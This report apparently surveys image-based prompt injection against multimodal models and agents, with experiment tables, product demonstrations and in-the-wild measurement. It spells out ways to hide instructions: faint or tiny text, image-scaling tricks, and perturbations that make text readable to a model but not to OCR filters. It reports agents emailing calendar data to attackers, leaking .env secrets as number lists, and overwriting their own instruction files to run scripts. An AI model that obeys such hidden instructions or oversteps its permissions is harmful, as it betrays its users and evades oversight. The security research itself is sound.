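An attacker can make written instructions harder to notice by shrinking them, fading them or moving them to the edge of the page. Chen and colleagues tested each option with Repeat-After-Me, an attack in which the attacker asks a model to begin its answer with a chosen string. By default, they fit the line across the top of a scanned document in the strongest contrast. They then varied one feature at a time and counted exact tool calls.

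| How the line appeared | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| In the middle of the page | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| On the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| On the right | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| 24-pixel letters | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| 12-pixel letters | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 8-pixel letters | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Background value 128 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Background value 178 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
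| Background value 238 | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The last three rows concern the colour behind the letters, which ranged from solid black, at 0, to nearly the colour of the page, at 238. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, every form of hiding substantially lowered the attack's success rate. When the line was faded almost completely, success fell from 47% to 0% on both models, and with 8-pixel letters it was 5% to 7%. An attacker who writes the instruction therefore has to leave it where a person could see it on these two models.

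Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, made the attacker's exact call 77% of the time with the faintest line and 76% of the time with the smallest letters. If the background values are ordinary pixel brightness and the page is white (255), the faintest background differed from the page by only 17 levels, about as much as a common perturbation budget allows. Text nearly as faint as a perturbation can therefore still make this model produce a tool call. No attack based on perturbations alone produced one in the same study.

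Part of the drop on the other two models may come more from the models not following the text than from failing to read it. Halving the contrast made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, where the typed request told the model to follow the text. In Chen and colleagues' test, where the user wanted something else, a background value of 128 reduced the success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 from 47% to 26%. The models and the goals differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

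Chen and colleagues' study had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would miss a line at each setting. Letters on a plain page may be easier to notice than an equally faint pattern spread across a busy photograph. But even the default line might look like a header or a scanner's label to someone who only glances at the document.

### Filters that read the text

Chen and colleagues tried three defences based on OCR, using GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to extract the text:

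- **Filtered text.** GPT-5-mini left out anything it took for an injection.
- **Filtered text with a warning.** The developer also told the main model to ignore any instruction that appeared in the image but not in the extract.
- **Labelled text.** GPT-5-mini extracted everything, and notices before and after the extract said that the text was untrusted.

In all three, the main model received the extract together with the original image. The table shows how often the attack still produced the exact tool call, along with the results for four defences that did not use OCR.

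| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Filtered text | 19% | 38% | 46% |
| Filtered text with a warning | 3% | 32% | 16% |
| Labelled text | 6% | 21% | 5% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 24% | 21% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 25% | 4% | 57% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 11% | 36% | 14% |
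| Instruction to call only tools the user asks for | 8% | 46% | 18% |

Filtering alone was the weakest of the OCR defences, which is unsurprising because it removes the injection from the extract but leaves it in the picture, where the main model can still read it. Labelling all the text worked better on average, even though it involved no attempt to detect the injection. Across the three models, the attack succeeded 11% of the time with labelling and 34% with filtering. Chen and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeded, not how often GPT-5-mini recognised the injected line. A system that rejected the whole image whenever it found an instruction might do better, but it would also reject some innocent documents.

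Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adapt the attacks in this table to the defences. They reused each line they had refined against the undefended model. Refinement accounted for most of the attack's success on the undefended Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could query the defended system would probably recover some of the success lost to the defences. The low figures are best read as protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or can't practise on it.

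A perturbation evades filters that check OCR transcripts because it adds no shapes that the OCR software would match to letters. The software returns only the text already in the image, if there is any, and the filter approves the harmless transcript.

However, an attacker who evades a text filter by using only perturbations also loses most of the ability to deliver commands, which is what the filter exists to stop. Perturbations alone have delivered very few commands to closed models. They mainly make a model misidentify what the picture shows, which a text filter was never meant to check. This gap matters for an image moderation service or a shopping agent, but much less for an agent whose main danger is an unwanted tool call.

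### Compression and resizing

Many services compress or resize images before a model receives them, but compression does not always remove a faint perturbation or leave rendered text effective. JPEG compression barely weakened Yuan and colleagues' perturbation-based transfer attack on Claude Opus 4.6, while it roughly halved the success of rendered text on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

This comparison is less surprising than it looks because Chen and colleagues compressed their images much more heavily and required an exact tool call, whereas the perturbation only had to change a description. Blurring weakens both methods similarly on OpenAI's models. A slight blur almost eliminated Yuan and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.4. Halving the resolution and then restoring it, which also blurs the image, reduced the success rate of rendered text to 4% on GPT-5.5.

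Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results on older models. After ordinary JPEG compression, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 97% of images with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini 2.5 and 68% with Claude 3.7. A stronger defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise along with much of the perturbation. At a light setting, it reduced the three rates to 72%, 56% and 20%. At a heavy setting, it reduced them to between 6% and 8%, but the generator came close to redrawing the picture. A company that reads receipts could hardly accept that, because the digits might change.

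These tests leave out resizing, which is a common step. Yuan and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, far below the size at which Anthropic and OpenAI shrink an upload, so their results don't show whether a perturbation computed on a large photograph would survive the reduction. Resizing can also help the attacker. Researchers have hidden text that becomes legible only when a product shrinks the image.

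### Whether the model objects

A model could report that an image looks tampered with. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in GPT-o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. It sometimes described suspicious artefacts, and in one example it marked the centre of the image as uncertain and examined it more closely, but its final answer still resembled the attacker's target image. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images with this model, so the occasional remarks gave little protection. A developer could still check the model's reasoning for such remarks and treat them as a warning.

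A model can read the attacker's words in rendered text, but this helps only if training has taught it how to respond to them. The last two rows of the defence table show the effect of explicit instructions from the developer. Telling the model to treat text in images as data reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 36% on GPT-5.5. Telling it to call only tools the user asks for had almost no effect on GPT-5.5, even though the instruction quoted Repeat-After-Me's usual opening as an example of an injection.

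### Text that is legible only to a model

An attack can combine written letters with a computed pattern. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) degraded pictures of harmful prompts until the attack failed, for instance by blurring the letters or making them tiny. They then computed a perturbation that moved each picture's features closer to those of the same prompt in typed form. They used four open embedding models as surrogates and did not need access to the target. In effect, the perturbation made the damaged letters readable to other models, while the picture looked much the same to a person.

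They tested 50 prompts under five kinds of degradation. The table gives success rates before and after the perturbation.

| Degradation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel letters | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 44% → 58% | 54% → 64% |
| 8-pixel letters | 0% → 10% | 0% → 8% | 88% → 82% | 68% → 64% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0% → 16% | 0% → 22% | 78% → 72% | 40% → 54% |
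| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0% → 8% | 0% → 14% | 86% → 74% | 76% → 64% |
| Heavy blur | 0% → 10% | 0% → 28% | 52% → 72% | 44% → 54% |

The reasons for failure help explain these numbers. With 6-pixel letters, all 50 attacks on GPT-4o failed, 35 because the model could not read the text and 10 because it refused. After the perturbation, reading failures fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28 because the model could now read the request, and only one attack succeeded. Under heavy blur, the perturbation cut Claude's empty replies from 39 to 14, and 14 of the 50 attacks succeeded. On Mistral-Large-3, the perturbation sometimes lowered the success rate, and under the combined degradation refusals rose from 1 to 7. Making text legible to a model can therefore lead to more refusals as well as more successful attacks.

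Balakrishnan and Mendapara also believe that the perturbation can weaken refusals directly. With rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19. The evidence for this is weaker because they had selected prompts that worked on GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images. Models do not always answer the same way twice, so a few of these images might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help to separate the perturbation's effect from chance.

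Cisco, which employs both researchers, states in a blog post about the research that such an image evades OCR filters as well as the model's own safety training, but the paper lists detection-based defences among the things it did not test. The claim is plausible for conventional OCR software, which struggles with heavy blur. It is less certain for a filter built on a vision-language model such as GPT-5-mini, because a perturbation that makes text legible to several unrelated models might also make it legible to the filter.

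A viewer would still see a block of blurred or tiny writing in these images, although the attack hides what the writing means. The perturbation budget was 32, which Yuan and colleagues consider far above the usual range for imperceptible changes. The prompts were jailbreaks with no competing request from a user, and each image took about two and a half hours to compute.

Even so, the method shows that people, OCR software and a model can differ in whether they can read the same text. CoTTA combined faint letters with a perturbation to steer answers, and here a perturbation lets the model read letters that it could no longer read. A defender who checks only for readable text, or only for unusual pixel patterns, could miss an attack that relies on both.

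### When nobody is watching

Hiding an attack from people is useful only if someone looks at the image. A user who uploads a photograph to a chatbot has probably seen it, and someone watching a computer-use agent may notice a strange banner on the screen. But an agent that reads product pages or sorts attachments unattended may process images that no person ever opens. In that case, people are no more likely to notice plain black text than an imperceptible perturbation, and only automated checks or the model itself can stop the attack.

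The result of an attack can also reveal it, however well the attacker hid the instruction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the user asked about a scanned form. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the question and then described the suspension of the user's nursing licence, a private detail invented for the test. Anyone reading that reply would know something had gone wrong.

An attack that triggers a tool call can be much harder to notice. In a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can connect to chat channels, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model made the attacker's call and wrote nothing else. A text message combined with an image succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and in every case on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They note that the attacker could then delete the messages. Other members of the channel might see the image briefly, but the agent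 would have acted by the time anyone read the words.

A seller on a shopping site cannot easily hide the evidence, because the photograph has to stay online for the attack to work, and customers, competitors and the site's staff can examine it. A written command in the picture would be hard to explain, but slight graininess from a perturbation could pass for poor compression.

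## Demonstrations against shipped products

Most experiments so far sent images straight to a model, along with instructions the researchers had written. A finished product surrounds the model with other software, which may resize the image, add the company's instructions, decide which tools the model can use and ask the user to approve risky actions. Since 2023, security researchers have published several demonstrations of image-based injection against such products.

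A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works, since someone who publishes a video of one success can leave out the failures. It also doesn't show whether criminals use the method, because the researchers act as both attacker and victim.

### Off-white letters in 2023

In October 2023, soon after ChatGPT became able to read images, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside made a picture that looked like a blank white square. It contained an instruction in off-white letters to mention a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora instead of describing the text, and GPT-4V followed it. The programmer Simon Willison discussed the example on his blog that month.

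The attack only made GPT-4V include an unwanted advertisement in its answer, and did not make it take an action. But Goodside needed no weights, gradients or surrogate models. GPT-4V read text far better than the small open-weight models of the time, which made it vulnerable to a much simpler attack.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a more harmful attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers gave it an image that looked harmless at full size. The software shrank the image before passing it to the model, which made a hidden instruction legible. The assistant then took data from the user's Google Calendar and emailed it to the attacker.

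The assistant sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The theft also depended on Zapier's default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken image either, so the user could not spot the instruction.

The trick exploits the way software shrinks pictures. It calculates each pixel of the small image from several pixels of the large one:

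small pixel = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here the x's are pixel values in the large image, and the w's are weights that add up to 1. Some methods give most pixels a weight of zero. Suppose the software turns each 8 × 8 block into a single pixel, using only the four pixels at the block's centre, each with a weight of ¼. In a dark block where every pixel has the value 20, the attacker raises those four to 100. The small pixel then also has the value 100, while the block's average brightness rises only from 20 to 25. Someone looking at the large image still sees a dark area. If the attacker does this in the right blocks, letters appear when the software shrinks the image.

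Real resizing methods can use more pixels and uneven weights. Bicubic interpolation, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones. For this method, Trail of Bits used least-squares optimisation to search for the pixel values that minimise the total squared difference between the shrunken image and the one the attacker wants.

The attacker can calculate the picture without running any model or using its gradients, because the weights in this formula belong to the resizing software. Once the letters have appeared, the model processes them like any other rendered text. The same picture could therefore work on several models behind the same resizing step, provided they obey the instruction. The attacker still needs to know how the product shrinks images, since software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits worked this out by submitting test patterns, such as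 checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions.

Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk about the attack, uses the phrase "invisible pixel perturbations". The phrase is reasonable, because the attacker computes changes that people are unlikely to notice. Unlike the perturbations in the transfer experiments, which contain no letters at any stage, these produce text when the image is shrunk. They also need not stay within a small perturbation budget. In the example above, four pixels change by 80 levels, five times a budget of 16, and stay inconspicuous because the other 60 do not change. OCR software would probably miss the text in the original upload but could find it in the shrunken version.

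Trail of Bits also demonstrated the attack on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark assistant, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so users saw a different image from the one the model received. The company's article describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. The conference abstract claims unauthorised tool use in Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. Neither gives a success rate.

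### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can answer questions about screenshots of web pages. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that a page could hijack this assistant. They hid instructions in an image in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet processed the hidden text as commands, which could direct the assistant to misuse its browser tools. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

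These colours show again that a perturbation budget is a poor measure of what people can see. A pale blue and a yellow of equal brightness can differ by a hundred levels in the blue channel. Software can easily separate the two colours, but people find small letters hard to read when they are as bright as their background.

Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used OCR to extract the words, but they could not confirm this because the browser's code is not public. If they are right, Comet converted the hidden writing into ordinary text and placed it next to the user's question without marking which was which. OCR would then have delivered the attack, but it could also have helped defend against it, because Perplexity could easily have used a filter to check the extracted words for injections before the model received them.

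The same article describes an attack on another browser, Fellou, that needed no hidden text. The user only had to ask the assistant to visit a page, and the browser sent the page's visible text to the model along with the request. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that both browsers failed to separate the user's instructions from content written by strangers. Images are therefore one of several ways to exploit the same weakness. A browser assistant acts with the user's own logins, so an attacker may be able to reach their email or bank through it.

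### Images in code repositories

Coding assistants often work in repositories, where strangers may contribute code and other files. In July 2026, two groups reported attacks that used images in repositories.

DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced an attack called InkJect in a press release. The attacker places an image containing hidden instructions in a public repository, and a developer later asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site's back end. In some cases the hidden text was white on white. In others, DeepKeep skewed or distorted the letters, which defeated OCR-based scanners but left the text readable to the model.

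DeepKeep's evidence is weak. It names four susceptible models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) but not the products in which it tested them. It says success rates varied between models but doesn't report them. The press release also wrongly claims that little more than a single academic paper had dealt with this kind of attack, when researchers had been publishing on image-based injection for three years.

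Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports a similar attack by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, and does name the products. The attacker begins with a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a software project. AI reviewers can catch a pull request that contains a plain-text instruction to steal passwords. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two such reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged one as high severity.

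The researchers therefore split the instruction between a text file and an image. The text file, AGENTS.md, which sets out a project's conventions for coding agents, told the agent to derive a harmless-sounding "build constant" from the image, which contained the malicious part. The text in the image did not have to be faint, because the attack relied on human reviewers reading the code and skipping the image.

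NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes what happens after someone accepts the changes. A developer asks a coding agent to write routine software. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image, and copies the contents of the project's .env file, where developers keep passwords and access keys, into the new code. It writes them as a list of numbers, so "key", for example, would become 107, 101, 121. Scanners that search code for passwords do not convert the numbers back into letters, so they miss the secrets, and the attacker can read them from the public code.

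The outcome depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code, which refused with every model the researchers tested. A coding tool decides which files the model sees and adds its own instructions, and Chen and colleagues had found that a developer's instructions could sharply reduce attack success on some models. Malwarebytes does not identify which feature of Claude Code made the difference, but the result suggests that testing a model on its own may not predict how a product will behave.

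In Ghostcommit, the reviewers caught the plain-text version before any coding agent could act on it, so the attack does not show that coding agents obey images more readily than text. DeepKeep's co-founder Yossi Altevet claims that placing an instruction in an image manipulated models that would refuse it as text. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts succeeded more often on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when typed than when placed in images. Injections may differ from jailbreaks in this respect, but DeepKeep published no figures that would show whether they do.

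For the Ghostcommit attack to work, someone has to accept the pull request, and the text in AGENTS.md has to direct the agent to the image and present it as trustworthy.

### An assistant that overwrote its own instructions

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of an attack on a particular product, the assistant OpenClaw. It was connected to a public Discord channel, and the attacker was an ordinary member of that channel. Each time OpenClaw starts, it loads several files into the model's standing instructions, including TOOLS.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md. The attacker wanted the assistant to overwrite one of these files with a sentence that permitted something forbidden, such as running commands from a certain web domain. The sentence would then carry the authority of the product's own instructions until someone noticed and removed it.

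OpenClaw already defended against this by instructing the model not to follow commands in outside data and by wrapping messages from untrusted users in further warnings. Chen and colleagues built a simulation with similar prompts and tried to trigger 100 different calls to the tool that writes files. As before, an attempt counted as a success only if the model produced the exact call and no other output.

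| Model | Typed text alone | Typed text and an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The researchers put serious effort into the text-only attacks, which used invented conversations to make the requests seem trustworthy and were refined by Claude Opus 4.6 over 1,600 steps. In the combined attack, a fixed text message was meant to make the model treat whatever followed as coming from the assistant's owner. The image then carried a Repeat-After-Me instruction, which the researchers refined until the model made the call.

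The image may not explain the whole difference, because the wording changed as well. The text-only attacks started from fake conversations, while the image used the Repeat-After-Me method. Chen and colleagues do not report testing the image's words as typed text, or the image without the message. The image may have helped because OpenClaw's warnings surrounded only the typed messages, but no experiment checked this. The results do show that defences that stopped every typed attack on GPT-5.5 failed against the combination of image and typed message.

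For the live demonstration, the researchers acted as an outside attacker and sent one of the images and one text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These led the agent to overwrite TOOLS.md. The researchers then asked it to download and run a script, and it did so on the owner's machine because the altered file made the request look authorised.

Chen and colleagues describe one such run and none on GPT-5.5. The simulated attack had succeeded every time on Gemini, so the live success mainly confirms that the simulation was close enough to the real product for an attack to carry over. No outsider was at risk because the agent ran in a private container (an isolated software environment) with invented personal files. According to the paper's ethics statement, the container also had no outbound connections to real services. This seems inconsistent with the agent being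 connected to Discord, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### Reports to vendors and possible fixes

Brave's researchers give the clearest disclosure timeline. They discovered the Comet problem and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice of publication the next day, and published the details on 21 October. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about InkJect. Chen and colleagues informed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In their statement, they do not mention OpenClaw's developers, who could stop the assistant from overwriting its own instructions. Trail of Bits and Malwarebytes mention no reports to the companies whose products the researchers attacked.

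None of these five accounts reports a fix. The products may have changed since the tests, so the results may not apply to current versions.

Image-scaling attacks should be easier to prevent than attacks that use legible text. Trail of Bits recommends rejecting oversized images instead of shrinking them or, where shrinking is unavoidable, showing users the version that the model receives. Neither measure stops a model from following instructions that are legible in the original image. For that, Trail of Bits recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. This would have interrupted the calendar theft, but it doesn't work for unattended agents because no user is present to confirm. Malwarebytes suggests restricting coding agents' access to secrets, which limits the damage even when an injection succeeds.

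### Perturbations computed with gradients

In all of these demonstrations, the products acted on text that the model or an OCR program read from an image. The text was faint, skewed, visible only after the image was downscaled, or in a file that nobody opened. None of these products took an action because of a perturbation computed with a model's gradients.

The closest results come from research set-ups. Aichberger and colleagues hijacked computer-use agents built on models whose weights they had, and Wu and colleagues attacked a shopping agent they assembled themselves, in a simulated shop. CoTTA induced a few exact tool calls from Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API, with the help of faint letters.

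Perturbed images have fooled shipped products in a more limited way. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, for example, give cases where chat interfaces misdescribed an image. An attacker could use the same perturbation to trigger an action only if the product acted on its own descriptions.

The lack of such a demonstration is only weak evidence that the attack is impossible. Researchers need only one working method to prove that a product is vulnerable, and rendered text is usually easier to try. A convincing demonstration would use an unmodified product and an image without text, and would show that the product takes the attacker's chosen action when given the perturbed image but not when given the original.

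## What has been found in real use

Trail of Bits and the other researchers who attacked shipped products showed what an attacker could do. In 2025 and 2026, several groups examined web pages, emails and files that strangers had published to learn what attackers actually do. They found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems, nearly all of them ordinary text in the code of web pages. One scam page also drew its instruction as pixels, and none of the groups reported an imperceptible perturbation. However, the largest searches looked only at text, so they would have missed both kinds of image attack.

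### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly one website or server.)

The researchers searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", because running an AI detector on that many pages would have cost too much. They then reviewed the matches, mostly by hand, since the same phrases appear in tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were genuine injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, across 285 hosts.

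The study's total of 15,387 injections includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Khodayari and colleagues retrieved only the Censys and Shodan records that matched their search phrases, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

About 70% of the 15,387 instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display. More than half of the total were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of the page. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, and the researchers opened those pages in a browser to see whether a visitor could read the text. They confirmed that 236 were visible and 2,703 were not. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they checked.

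Some of the text the researchers counted as hidden may be readable. They included any text whose contrast with its background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Grey letters with a pixel value of 119 on a white page fall just below that limit, and most people can read them easily. The researchers also counted text outside the visible part of the browser window, which may include text visitors can reach by scrolling.

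The instructions had a wide range of purposes, and some had more than one.

| What the instruction was for | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the reuse of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
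| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

Few of the prompt injections found on websites are attacks on an assistant's user. Many come from site owners who object to AI systems collecting their content, and the most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, and only 13 instructions in the whole collection tried to extract secrets.

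The instructions were also repetitive. When the researchers grouped those that differed by only a few words, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. They report that 99% of the instructions were direct attempts to override the model's task. That share must be partly due to the search method, because many of the search phrases were themselves override commands. The search could easily have missed a subtler instruction, such as Chen and colleagues' request to begin an answer with a certain string, even if it appeared on the page as ordinary text.

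Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They took 100 pages, each with a different instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them in four formats, which produced 5,200 responses. The models followed the instruction 3.9% of the time when given the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when given its HTML code. Small models were the most susceptible, following the instruction 8% of the time on plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed an instruction in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

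The plain-text rate may understate the danger from instructions that reach a model. Converting a page to plain text normally removes its headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions may have been removed before the model read the page. None of the four formats was an image, so the results don't show how often a model would follow the same words in a picture.

### Rising numbers, simple methods

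In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl. The researchers first looked for familiar injection phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each one was part of the page's normal content, and finally reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests that AI systems stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious attempts were mostly crude, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published the year before.

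Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3). But Google doesn't give the underlying counts, and a rise from 50 cases to 66 could easily be chance, while a rise from 500 to 660 would be hard to explain that way. One site can also add many cases at once, as in Khodayari and colleagues' data, where a single host carried the same template on 540 pages.

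Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. Four had the instruction in a code comment, four in a page element that visitors could not see, one in metadata and one in plain view. One instruction was for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another was to make a donation, and another was to delete what looks like a backup directory. Others were to write a poem about corn and to keep inserting the word "cows".

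Sewani concludes that attackers are using indirect prompt injection as a weapon, while Google saw mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners. The evidence fits Google's description better. Sewani selected ten cases and gives no total for comparison. The post also does not identify any AI agent that carried out the instructions, so a request for $5,000 is evidence only of what its author wanted.

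### Attempts to fool AI reviewers

The clearest criminal uses target AI systems that check content. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attacker had numbered the attempts in the code and labelled them by technique. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world injection against an AI advertisement reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

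Attackers also target email scanners. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, analysed a phishing campaign that imitated shared documents to steal passwords. The sender had added small grey text below the fake message, after a long blank space. The text resembled a browser's technical data and was written as though an AI were speaking. Scholten and Filar believe it was meant to distract an AI scanner from the phishing link. Their employer, Sublime, sells the email security software that flagged the message. They say that almost all the injections they have seen in the wild try to get a security tool to return a verdict of "harmless".

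SC Media reports a similar campaign in which hidden text described a malicious email as a routine, low-risk invoice. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that contained an instruction for any AI model analysing it. The instruction failed against some models, and the sample looked like an unfinished prototype.

In all of these cases, the attacker wanted a wrong verdict. A transferred perturbation is more likely to cause a wrong verdict than to trigger a tool call, so a scammer whose advertisement is a photograph might find one useful. The attackers in the three email and malware cases, however, wrote their instructions as text.

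### Hidden text in papers and résumés

People have also hidden instructions in documents they expect an AI system to assess. Unit 42's list of earlier real cases includes résumés with "hire me" prompts and academic papers whose authors tried to manipulate reviews. The Guardian reported in July 2025 that scientists had hidden prompts in papers to obtain positive peer reviews.

Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promoted job candidates, spread over 40 web pages on 23 hosts. One told the AI to give a candidate full marks in every category and take five points off everyone else.

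The usual ways of hiding text in such documents would not work on a model that receives only an image of the page. If an applicant adds white text to a white page, software that extracts text from the file will pass the instruction to the model. If the software converts the page to an image instead, the instruction disappears because the letters and the background have the same pixel values. The applicant would need letters that differ slightly from the background, like the off-white ones Riley Goodside used against GPT-4V. Text with zero size or a position off the screen also leaves no trace in a screenshot.

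Most hidden instructions found so far seem to have been written for AI systems that read a page's text or code. Of the 15,387 instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, only the 236 confirmed as visible (1.5%) would definitely show up in a screenshot, although some of the faint ones probably would too.

### The nearest thing to a real image attack

The scam page in Unit 42's report is the closest example of real use. In one of its 24 prompt injection attempts, a script drew the instruction as rendered text on a canvas, an area of a web page that holds pixels instead of text. Software that reads only the page's text misses the instruction, but Unit 42 notes that some AI-based scrapers could still extract it, for example by using OCR. The attacker also tried many other techniques on the same page, and Unit 42 doesn't say whether any model read the canvas.

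Another attempt on the page put the instruction in the source code of an SVG file. SVG is an image format, but it stores shapes and words as code, so a model reading the source would receive the instruction as typed text.

Khodayari and colleagues also found one instruction in an image's alt text, the written description a web page provides for people who can't see the image. The instruction's author had not changed the image itself.

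### What a text search cannot find

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases in page source and headers. The source gives a photograph's address and sometimes a description, but not the words visible in the photograph. The search would therefore miss an instruction written in an image, even in large, clear letters, as well as one hidden in a perturbation. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses injections in images and may underestimate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. They present their count as a lower bound on explicit text injections.

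Google's search has the same limitation because it used each page's source code and extracted plain text, which don't include the contents of pictures. The archive also omits most social media, where people share large numbers of images. Sewani also found cases through trigger phrases. The three searches had consistent results for images mainly because none of them examined the contents of pictures.

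The reports also overlap, so their totals should not be added together. The page that asks for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's report and Sewani's, and a joke that tells the AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and Khodayari and colleagues' examples.

A search for rendered text would be fairly easy to build. OCR software could extract the words from each image, and the search could then look for the same phrases as before. It would miss some distorted or very faint letters and turn up some images that aren't attacks. Unit 42's own article, for example, contains screenshots of real injections, with a notice that AI agents should not run OCR on them.

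Searching for perturbations would be much harder. A detector could have a model describe each image before and after a slight blur, and flag those whose descriptions changed a lot. This might catch some attacks, because a slight blur nearly eliminated one transfer attack on GPT-5.4. But a blur can also change the description of an ordinary image, especially one with small details. If the detector wrongly flagged one clean image in a thousand, a search of 1.2 billion images would produce 1.2 million false alarms, whereas Khodayari and colleagues had 31,206 matches to review in total.

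### How common could undetected attacks be?

A search that finds nothing can still limit how common something is, provided it had a reasonable chance of finding it. Suppose researchers inspect n images chosen at random, a share p of all images contain an attack, and the detector catches a share s of those attacks. The chance that they find none is

P(none found) = (1 − p × s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × s)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n × p × s must equal 3, which gives

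p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

With one million images and a detector that catches half of the attacks, the bound is 3 / 500,000, or 6 per million. The table shows how much the bound depends on the detector.

| Images inspected, with none found | Share of attacks the detector catches | Upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 3 per million |
| 1 million | 50% | 6 per million |
| 1 million | 1% | 300 per million |
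| 100 million | 1% | 3 per million |
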